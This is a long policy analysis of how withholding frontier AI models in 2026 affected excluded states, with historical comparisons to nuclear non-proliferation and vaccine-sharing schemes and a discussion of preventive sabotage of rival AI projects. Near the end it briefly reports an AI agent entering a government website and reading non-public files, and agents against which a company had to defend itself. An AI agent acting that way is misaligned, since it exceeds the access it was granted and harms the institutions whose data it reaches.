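Researchers could best start with patching records, checking how many machines still had the flaws that Mythos found in April when GLM-5.3 came out. They should count approved organisations, other American organisations and those in excluded states separately. If hospitals in Kenya had installed most of the fixes, narrow access would have protected people outside the programme. If the partners alone were safer, the head start would have left everyone else exposed, and earlier access or outside engineers would be more useful than a longer delay.

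Analysts could test the security argument for withholding access by tracking whether successful attacks rise after an open model matches a restricted one. They would have to track attacks for a year or so, because criminals also need time to adapt. A sharp rise concentrated in unpatched systems would support holding back the next model's weights while giving the owners of those systems earlier access to the model. If attacks barely changed, the security argument would be much weaker.

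Developers could publish how often approved users lose a login, break the rules or try to copy a model, broken down by type of organisation and form of access. If foreign cyber agencies had these problems no more often than American banks, the risk of leakage would give Washington little reason to put the banks first. Frequent theft from partners would favour a shorter list of approved users, or at least weaker forms of access.

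Companies could also report when their own researchers first used each model, so that outsiders could measure the lead from that date. If the lead kept growing, exclusion would do far more harm, because the excluded states might never catch up. The home state would also be less willing to share, because it would be giving up a much larger advantage.

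## Whether exclusion breeds resentment and conflict

Refusing a country early access can leave its hospitals exposed to attack for extra months, and it can also change how its government behaves towards the home state. Advocates of wide access often warn that exclusion will breed resentment, and some warn of war. These warnings rest on three different mechanisms: an excluded state may be angry at unfair treatment, fear what a rival will do with its lead, or simply look for a more reliable supplier. A concession that addresses one of these may do nothing about the others.

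### Anger, fear and the search for another supplier

Researchers who study status argue that states fight over rank as well as territory. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Jonathan Renshon finds that states with less standing than they think they deserve are more likely to start conflicts. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Richard Ned Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 and found that a desire for standing motivated 62 of them, compared with 19 for security. His totals depend on judging leaders' motives, which is hard when a leader wanted both land and respect. Neither book is about access to technology, and getting an AI system later than other states is a smaller humiliation than most of those that led to war.

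Exclusion can lead to conflict through fear, even if the excluded state doesn't feel insulted. As James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a state that expects a rival to become much stronger may do better by fighting now, even if the rival offers generous terms, because nothing will force the rival to honour them once it is stronger.

Suppose two states, a leader and a follower, divide something worth 100 a year for ten years. The follower has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year on. The winner takes everything that remains, and the follower loses 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 to the follower. If it waits, the leader can give it the whole 100 this year, but after that the leader need offer only a total of 0.2 × 900 − 10 = 170, which is what the follower could expect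 from fighting then. Waiting is worth at most 270, so the follower attacks. If nuclear retaliation raised the follower's losses from fighting to 450, attacking now would be worth only 50, and the leader could easily offer it more than that to keep the peace. A preventive war therefore makes sense only if the attacker expects a large, lasting loss of power and thinks it can bear the losses from fighting.

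Looking for another supplier is much more mundane. A bank that might lose the model it uses for security will look for a second one, just as it might pay for a second internet connection. Diplomats call it hedging when a government keeps dealing with its main supplier while buying or building an alternative, and both friends and enemies of the home state do it.

| Mechanism | Who should react most | What they would do | What would calm them |
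|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at unfair treatment | States that think they rank too low, even if they hardly use the model | Protest, stay out of agreements, pay to make a point | Equal treatment or a say in the rules |
| Fear of a rival's power | Rivals of the state that holds the model | Spy, arm, sabotage or attack | Limits on the rival, or the same capability |
| Search for another supplier | Heavy users, whether friendly or not | Sign other contracts, fund models at home | Dependable supply |

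Public complaints are weak evidence that exclusion breeds resentment or conflict, because a government that only wants a better deal also has reason to sound insulted. Budgets, contracts, rejected treaties and military preparations are better evidence, because they require a government to spend money or give something up.

### India outside the nuclear order

During the 1960s negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), India wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations comparable to everyone else's. The final treaty formally ranked states by letting five keep their nuclear weapons, and India refused to sign it. India was still outside the treaty decades later, when it conducted nuclear tests in 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

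India also had security concerns. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. India then asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for security guarantees and got none that satisfied it. When India tested five devices in May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton about a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962, and about Pakistan, which had a secret weapons programme. The letter isn't conclusive about India's motives, because an American president was more likely to accept a security argument than a complaint about status.

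The timing of the first test fits neither explanation very well. India tested almost ten years after China did, a long delay if fear was the motive, and four years after the NPT came into force. The political scientist Scott Sagan emphasises domestic politics instead. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was in political trouble at home in 1974, and polls showed her support rising by about a third in the month after the test. Discriminatory treaties probably did affect the timing of India's testing in the 1990s. States extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995 and agreed a ban on nuclear tests the following year, so India had reason to expect worse consequences if it tested later.

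Other countries' histories help separate the effects of resentment from those of security concerns. Brazil also rejected the NPT as discriminatory and stayed out until 1998. Argentina stayed out until 1995. Both had nuclear programmes and some reason to distrust each other, but neither built a bomb. Japan, which had American protection, took six years to ratify the treaty after signing it. India, which faced a nuclear-armed neighbour without such protection, did build a bomb. Resentment seems to explain fairly well why states stayed outside the treaty, but a serious threat explains much better which of them built weapons.

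The suppliers' reaction then gave India a reason to guard against being cut off. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1992, its members had agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries like India that kept some nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The United States had promised in 1963 to supply fuel for the power station at Tarapur, but Congress passed a law in 1978 that restricted such exports. In 1982, France agreed to supply the fuel instead. India also built its own reactors, which slowed its civilian programme, and continued its weapons work.

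In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules, letting it buy reactors and fuel without joining the NPT or giving up its nuclear weapons. In return, India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test again. The exemption brought India closer to the United States and put more of its reactors under inspection, so relaxing a restriction can win cooperation even after a long quarrel. But India was a large market, and the United States wanted it as a counterweight to China. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. An excluded state could conclude that defiance works if the state is important enough.

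India built its own weapons and found other suppliers when nuclear powers shut it out, but it never attacked any of those powers for doing so. Its tests in 1998 led Pakistan to test within weeks. An excluded state's reaction may therefore harm people in neighboring countries rather than in the state that excluded it.

### Europe looks for another model

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the 12 companies closest to the programme were all American, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, which relays reporting by Politico. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. On the continent, only Germany's cybersecurity agency said it had entered talks with the company about Mythos, and it had not yet tested the model. Claudia Plattner, the agency's head, said whether such tools would be on the open market had profound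 implications for national and European sovereignty. A spokesman for its Dutch counterpart said that without technical details it was hard to verify what the newly discovered flaws meant in practice.

European institutions then looked for alternatives to Mythos. Semafor reported in May that the French company Mistral was said to be in talks with European banks about a similar cybersecurity model. By July the European Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still asking Anthropic for Mythos. According to Ya Libnan, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and wanted a broader dialogue with Washington on frontier models and chips. But he said EU legislation "is not up for negotiation".

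This looks much more like a search for suppliers than resentment. The EU joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition while Washington was restricting the EU's access to models, which it probably would not have done if it were acting mainly out of resentment. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments had decided to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit if they did, but the EU's behaviour fits his description.

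The remark about legislation could still reflect a concern for status. European officials were used to setting rules for American technology companies, and Antena 3 says the episode damaged the EU's identity as a leading regulator. If Washington had offered Mythos in exchange for weaker European AI rules, the EU's answer would have shown how much it valued that identity.

### June: access ends overnight

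The June order drew reactions from many more countries, some of which had hardly begun to use the two models. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only a few days. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist", according to the Brazilian newspaper column *O interruptor da Inteligência Artificial* (Teixeira, 2026). He was complaining about how Washington had treated its allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong in this case but that it would be a mistake not to learn from it, which was closer to an argument for hedging.

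Brazilian writers make the fullest complaint about fairness. *A nacionalidade como critério de exclusão de acesso* (Medina, 2026) objects that the order sorted people by origin and ignored their conduct and the risk they posed. A foreign customer would pay the same price and hand over the same data as an American, but get a worse product. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, who were already subject to American law and bound by confidentiality agreements. Correio Braziliense's *IA como arma de Estado* (2026) argued that the rest of the world now had only a precarious licence to use advanced AI and should finance local or regional alternatives. The article wrongly said that American users had kept their access, which made the insult look greater than it was. Both are opinion pieces and therefore weak evidence of what Brazil's government will do, although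 a government that wants public money for domestic models would find them useful.

In South Africa, the start-up founder Dewald van Staden woke up to find that his 275 software agents had stopped working. In TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*, he compared the order to rich countries' hoarding of Covid-19 vaccines. The article also warned that the United States might drive poorer countries towards Beijing. African governments learned of the order from the news on Monday, three days after it took effect, according to the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*.

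African states have few good ways to respond. The Atlantic Council article notes that Chinese companies already supply parts of the AI systems in several African countries, often more cheaply, but a country that switches to them would depend on a different foreign power. Building shared computing capacity in Africa could take five to ten years. Requiring American companies to put servers in Nairobi or Lagos would help with speed but might not protect anyone from an export order, since American law can reach the companies wherever their machines are. The article recommends that African states negotiate for access as a bloc, because that is the only option they could use soon. It cites the American restriction of strong encryption in the 1990s as a precedent, when the EU won better terms for its members first and African states benefited later.

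Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, suggests a cheaper hedge. African countries have less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, so they can't train a frontier model for now. They could run small open models on their own devices for services such as clinics and farm advice, and use foreign frontier models only for work that could continue without them. Nobody can revoke a model that a ministry has downloaded. The plan is weak on cyber defence, because a small model may miss the flaws that Mythos would find.

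The African case also shows a problem with judging exclusion by the trouble it causes. A poor government may have as strong a complaint as France but much less ability to act on it. If a home state shared access only with countries able to retaliate, it would be rewarding their strength. Even if Malawi did nothing damaging in response, it might still object to the rule.

### What India asked for

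India's reaction is better documented. Das and Aryan (2026) report in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that Anthropic had included India in Project Glasswing only weeks before the order. Pankit Desai, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, told them that losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback. Another security executive, Neehar Pathare, said Indian banks and payment companies had been designing automated testing around these models, and that going back to older tools would lengthen repairs from hours to weeks. Pathare sells security services, and his estimate concerns systems that the companies were still designing.

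Officials raised the matter at the Pax Silica summit in Washington in late June. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that American officials had assured India that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off". *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes him as saying that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners". The second version is weaker, because the US government decides who counts as a trusted partner and could end India's access by changing India's status. Krishnan described an understanding, which is easier to abandon than a contract with a notice period.

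India's government also hedged by starting work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and wider use of open-source models. Deccan Herald's *India cannot delay AI sovereignty* complains that the country's technology companies earned fortunes servicing Western systems without building their own. Business Today's *Why Nandan Nilekani is facing social media heat after US Anthropic curbs* reports criticism of Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, who had said in 2024 that India should leave large language models to "the big boys" in Silicon Valley and concentrate on uses for them.

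This policy predates the June order. Das and Aryan note that the government was already seeking a much larger budget for its national AI programme, which had launched four models earlier in the year. The order strengthened the position of people who already wanted domestic models. It may have had a similar effect in Britain, where the minister Kanishka Narayan cited the suspension in support of the government's existing programme for British AI and its recently announced £1.1 billion package for the AI chip industry. Measuring how much spending the order caused would require budgets from before and after it, and comparable countries that kept access, but there are none because everyone lost access at once.

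In November India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. India stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own nuclear weapons, but on AI it has so far worked inside the American coalition while funding some hedges against it.

### Rules nobody could read

Some governments seemed to mind the uncertainty as much as the restriction. According to Stanciuc, by July's NATO summit in Ankara, Washington's swings between restricting and widening access had frustrated European allies, which demanded access and kept building their own military AI. The subject hardly appeared on the official agenda. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, took a cooperative position, arguing that NATO could use the same capabilities as its adversaries if it moved first.

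The Emirates' request to help set common standards makes sense for a state that cannot find out what the current ones are. A government can improve its security to meet a published condition, but if officials may change that condition next month, helping to write it is more useful than meeting it.

Governments asked for different things depending on how they had been excluded. The EU, which had been refused a model, asked for it again and took a competitor's. The Emirates wanted to help shape the rules. India, which had been given access and then lost it, asked above all for no more "abrupt cutoffs". Withdrawal caused the widest outcry of the three, but the comparison is imperfect because the June order also covered every foreign country and sorted people by nationality. Either feature could have angered governments even if the cutoff had not been sudden.

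Sudden withdrawal, however, is likely to do more harm than refusal because users may have come to depend on the system. A bank that Anthropic refused in April could keep its old testing methods, but one that had dismissed its testers and rebuilt its work around Mythos would have been worse off in June than if it had never had access. A home state that wants to keep its allies might therefore do better to offer modest access on dependable terms than generous access that an official can suddenly end.

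### China's fear, and its own restrictions

China is the main case in which fear of a rival seems to matter. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, citing Reuters, reported that Chinese officials worried the United States could use Mythos to find software flaws and attack Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued that China should develop an equivalent. His company might well profit from that, but the officials' worry was reasonable because American intelligence agencies had the model and China did not.

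In June and July, China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The limits could cover open-weight and unreleased models. Officials also asked companies whether foreign users should still be able to download model weights, according to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. The government had not yet made a final decision.

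It is unclear how much of this was a response to American exclusion. A Business Standard column notes that Chinese legal scholars had met some months before to draft a law that could restrict frontier models, and officials also wanted to keep Western investors from buying Chinese start-ups. Those look like ordinary aims of industrial policy. But the same column points out that China had used its cheap models to extend its economic influence. Restricting them would mean giving up that advantage, which makes a real security concern more plausible. The American measures may have hastened restrictions that Beijing partly wanted anyway.

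Chinese limits on releasing models would most hurt states that have no part in the rivalry. A hospital in Kenya that Anthropic turned away could use an open Chinese model instead, and several of the African and Indian plans for hedging depend on such models. Weights already on the hospital's computers would keep working, but they would fall further behind newer models each year, and the hospital might never get the next version. If both powers restrict their best models because they fear each other, the hospital could not get those models from either one.

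After the San Francisco signing, China objected to exclusive groupings. This sounds like a complaint about status, but China was badly placed to make it while considering restrictions of its own. Although the two governments feared each other's AI, VOA (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials were meanwhile discussing how to warn each other of serious AI incidents, partly to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. The warning channel was not yet working in mid-November.

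### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They reason that a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might invent weapons that nobody could counter, or find the submarines that carry another country's nuclear missiles. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, so the rival would have reason to stop the project before it was finished.

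They expect the rival to start with spying. It might then use a well-placed or blackmailed insider to tamper with the training data, or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station with malware. Missiles would come next, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. Protecting a project from all this would be very hard. A large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could interfere during construction.

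A government that expects such attacks should decide not to seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers, and say it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

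The nuclear comparison is weak in one respect, because here a government has to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's training run will produce. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, and would have known if it had been attacked. Progress in AI is gradual and much of it happens inside companies, so China might not know which run was dangerous until it was too late, or it might attack a harmless one.

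An open attack on an American data centre would also risk war with a nuclear power, and so the heavy losses described in the example of the follower. The precedents the paper cites were never carried out. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Preventive strikes have since been carried out against three countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. This suggests that a small country building a frontier data centre has more reason to worry about air strikes than the United States or China does.

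Covert sabotage avoids some of that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attacker could make sabotage look like bad luck. But a victim that believes it was bad luck won't take the attack as a warning to stop. The attacker must reveal enough to deter the project but not enough to start a war. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet malware, which the paper cites, destroyed around a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A developer with a model like Mythos could also use it to find and repair the flaws a saboteur would need.

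A defender of the theory could answer that a few months' delay is valuable if the leader is close to an irreversible advantage. That is right, but the danger then depends on how long the lead will last. China's best open models were only months behind American ones in 2026, so China could expect to match today's best models fairly soon. It would have much more reason to attack if it believed the leader's advantage was becoming permanent, for example because American companies were using secret models to speed up their own research.

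Sharing models early would not remove that motive. In this argument, the rival fears a project that aims at dominance, and a Mythos account would not stop the United States from training a far stronger model. The account might even help the rival find a way into the data centre. Inspections or agreed limits on training would address the fear more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction or attack infrastructure away from terrorists and small hostile states, and they do not argue for wide access.

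No state is publicly known to have attacked another state's AI project because it was denied access to a model. This is only moderately reassuring, since secret sabotage might go unnoticed. The public record for 2026 consists of contracts with other suppliers, plans for domestic infrastructure, talks about export controls and much angry commentary. This is enough to say confidently that excluded states hedge. Violent conflict over access is still a prediction, which would become more credible if a government publicly threatened a named data centre, or if states began moving their largest data centres away from cities for fear of attack.

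## Whether the states that hold the systems would keep to a sharing rule

Excluded states look for other suppliers partly because they doubt that a home state would keep a promise to share. No emergency has yet tested the promise that Indian officials brought back from Washington in June 2026. Promises to share vaccines have a longer record. Governments promised to share Covid-19 vaccines before any existed, then had to decide whether to keep that promise while their own citizens were dying.

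### COVAX and the doses outside it

COVAX was an international scheme set up in April 2020 to buy and share Covid-19 vaccines. The World Health Organization ran it with Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which pays for vaccine development. Under the plan, rich members would buy their own doses through the scheme, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. Each member would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people. After that, countries at greater risk from the virus would get more.

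COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its first shipment, of 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on 24 February, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. In September COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion, and it delivered roughly 900 million. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, while most people in rich countries had received two.

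COVAX's rule applied only to the doses it obtained, and its members were free to buy elsewhere. Britain and the United States ordered 400 million doses from AstraZeneca in May 2020, four months before the deadline for joining the scheme. Canada reserved enough vaccine to cover its population several times over and still drew doses from COVAX in the spring of 2021. This broke no rule, because a country's share depended on its population and not on what it had already bought. The Fair Priority Model would have ranked countries by need from the start, but it could not have allocated doses that rich countries had already taken.

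COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports, and the company did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. Most of the countries that went without doses were poorer than India. Contracts gave buyers little protection when a government intervened. Also in March 2021, Italy blocked the export of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses that Australia had ordered.

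COVAX delivered nearly 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, and many countries would have had far fewer without it. Its main failure was that doses arrived late. A similar delay would do more damage to a scheme for sharing a model like Mythos, because attackers may have an equivalent model after about six months, and a hospital that got access eight months late would then have no head start.

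### Indonesia's virus samples

In an earlier dispute, Indonesia was left out of the vaccine supply but had virus samples that vaccine makers needed. Influenza changes constantly, so the makers rely on recent samples, which laboratories around the world had sent to a WHO network free of charge since 1952. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its government stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company had used one to make a vaccine that Indonesia would have to buy at a price few of its people could afford.

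Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, argued that a country that supplied the virus should have a claim on the vaccine. Critics replied that without new samples nobody could tell whether H5N1 was starting to spread more easily between people, which put Indonesians at risk too. The critics were right about the danger, but it also led other governments to agree to negotiate.

The talks were still going on when a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, and Australia made its own manufacturer fill domestic orders before American ones. WHO sent donated doses to 77 countries, but only in 2010, after the worst had passed in most of them.

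In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that wants virus samples from WHO's laboratory network must first sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line. Another is to reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year, half of its running costs.

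Covid-19 did not test these contracts, because they cover only influenza. A government could still stop a company from exporting the doses it had promised. But WHO would enter the next influenza pandemic with a legal claim to part of the supply, a claim COVAX did not have in early 2020.

### A fifth of production, on paper

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, extends this idea to other diseases. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the text, sets out the main terms. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices.

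This 20% is a share of production, whereas COVAX's was a share of each country's population. If the poorer half of the world's population relied entirely on WHO's fifth of production and the richer half bought the rest, the poorer half would receive one dose for every four that went to the richer half. That is far from equal, though many countries fared worse in early 2021.

The WHO pandemic agreement cannot take effect until governments finish an annex on how countries will share dangerous viruses and bacteria and what they will receive in return. Governments missed their first deadline in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text, and negotiators planned three more rounds before a new deadline in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They have not even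 settled the definition of a participating manufacturer. The United States, where Pfizer and Moderna are based, left WHO in January 2026 and is therefore outside the talks.

The main dispute is about contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that regional groups of developing countries asked in September for standard, binding contracts with manufacturers. African countries want manufacturers to sign before seeing any data on a virus. Indonesia, speaking for an alliance of developing countries, said that what countries get in return for samples should be "just as clear and agreed beforehand" as the terms for sharing them. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised the approach as "transactional".

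The EU is home to large vaccine makers but spent much of 2026 waiting for access to an American AI model. Its resistance to binding duties on its own companies suggests that governments' views on sharing depend a good deal on whether they have the scarce product.

### Why some promises were easier to believe

| Scheme | When governments agreed it | What excluded states could withhold | Whom it bound | Result |
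|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVAX | During the pandemic | Very little | The scheme itself, but not its members' other purchases | Under half its target in 2021 |
| Influenza framework | Before the next influenza pandemic | Virus samples | Companies that signed contracts | Untested |
| Pandemic Agreement | Before the next pandemic, if they finish it | Samples and genetic data | Companies, once the annex exists | Not in force |

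Agreeing before an emergency helps because governments don't yet know which of them will need help. In 2011 any country might have been hit first by the next influenza pandemic, and its own vaccine factories might have failed, so a promise to share was partly insurance. By May 2020 rich governments could see that they would get vaccine early, so COVAX had little to offer them.

There is less of this uncertainty with AI. American officials know that the next leading model will probably be American, so a promise to share it looks to them like giving up an advantage. They are less sure about 2030. Chinese open models were only months behind in 2026, and Americans who fear that China might lead one day have some reason to want a rule that would bind China too.

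Having something to exchange also gives the home state something to lose if it breaks its word. Each promise should be small enough that breaking it gains the home state less than it would lose. Suppose a sharing arrangement is worth 30 to a home state over the coming years, and the other members will end it if the home state cheats. If access changes hands in six-month blocks and cheating for six months gains 60, the home state cheats. If the members renew the exchange every month and cheating for a month gains 10, it keeps the arrangement going. Accounts on a developer's servers suit monthly renewal. But with a sufficiently powerful new model, cheating might gain more than 30 in the first month, and excluded states would want access to that model most.

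A contract with a producer sets out precise promises, and the customer can take the company to court for breaking them. But the American directive of June 2026 overrode Anthropic's agreements with every foreign customer, much as Italy's decision overrode AstraZeneca's agreement with Australia. An AI contract would therefore need a matching commitment from the producer's home state, such as an export licence issued in advance that officials could suspend only after a stated notice period.

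### What excluded states could trade

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in principle demand early access in return for supplying them. But a factory that stopped receiving new machines would keep running the ones it had. AI developers might not feel the effect for a year or more, and by then the disputed head start would be over. Refusing to repair existing machines would work faster, as would a halt in chip deliveries from Taiwan. The United States could also retaliate by blocking exports of ASML's light sources, which come from San Diego. The Dutch threat would be more useful for protecting access to later models than for gaining access to the current one.

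Minerals can have a quicker effect when one country controls the supply. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, motors and weapons. According to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, China's shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, and Washington was asking Beijing to relax its limits. One analyst quoted there thinks China has won some easing of technology restrictions, but the United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips the same week.

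Large markets give India and the EU another kind of leverage. American developers want the revenue, and American officials want American systems to become the world's default. A group of countries could require any developer selling ordinary models there to reserve some capacity on its restricted models for their hospitals and utilities. This would resemble the influenza contracts, with market access taking the place of virus samples. The threat to exclude a developer is believable only if customers have an alternative, and some do. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. But a bank that gave up Mythos would probably be worse at finding the hardest flaws.

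A country with cheap electricity, such as Norway or the United Arab Emirates, could offer data centre sites on condition that its own agencies get early access. Once a developer has built there, the host can threaten to cut the power or refuse permission to expand. A developer's home state that worries about this will keep its most sensitive models at home, so a host that seems too willing to make such threats may lose its leverage.

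The closest counterpart to Indonesia's samples may be evidence of attacks. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website and read non-public files. OpenAI would want the Australian government's records to find out exactly what the agent did. Hospitals and banks in poor countries as well as rich ones could also supply samples of AI-written malware. But countries that withheld such evidence would delay their own protection, and American companies probably see enough attacks at home to need little of it. A poor country acting alone would get a weak bargain. A bloc such as the African Union might do better by combining attack reports with a promise of common market terms.

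### Restraint in exchange for access

A state can also offer not to build a dangerous model, as non-nuclear states promised not to build the bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty along these lines, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless development stops. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier.

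Other countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined the treaty, and might face sanctions if they refused. A council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could later admit states with particular leverage over AI. Because the treaty would stop new frontier models, members would get access only to existing, permitted systems, and there would be no early access to distribute.

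The draft is still useful for judging what each state's restraint is worth. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. China's restraint is therefore worth a great deal to the United States now. France's is worth much less until China has also stopped, when France would become one of the few countries able to break the pause. French negotiators would therefore do better to settle terms after the United States and China had committed to stopping.

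The exchange is also lopsided, because the home state can withdraw access in an afternoon, while a state that has closed its frontier programme, lost researchers and let its chips age would need years to rebuild. The state giving up its programme could ask to keep its chips under seal and inspection, with the right to restart if access ends without cause. Its partners would then have less assurance, since a programme that can restart quickly makes cheating easier.

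### What governments said in the autumn of 2026

On 23 September France convened the first Security Council meeting on the dangers of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for common standards, tests and incident reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Neither proposal would require a developer to share a restricted model.

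Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and urged each country to make its own laws, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). President Trump took the same position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, saying he would not allow any global regulation that restrained the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

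That position excludes a UN regulator with power over American companies. It still allows an agreement in which the United States provides access in exchange for something, because such an agreement need not regulate anyone. However, the United States has not promised such access in its supply-chain declarations, and the administration has shown no interest in adding it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI is "a shared asset for all humanity" and attacked great powers that use monopoly to keep their lead (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-based World Internet Conference, argues for a UN-centred system that would give all countries equal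 chances to develop and use AI. China's open models, which anyone can download, lend these statements some support, but Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to its best models. A country that is behind has more to gain from a sharing rule than the leader does, so China's conduct if it took the lead would be a better test of whether it would keep to one.

France wanted rules made within the UN. According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue must be based on consensus. Two permanent members therefore opposed international control for different reasons, and either could veto a binding resolution.

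Britain may have the best opportunity to propose a modest rule on access. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union, and it can only agree by consensus. Britain lost access itself in June 2026, so it has a reason to ask for published conditions and notice before a cutoff. Washington would give up less by agreeing to those than by promising to share every model.

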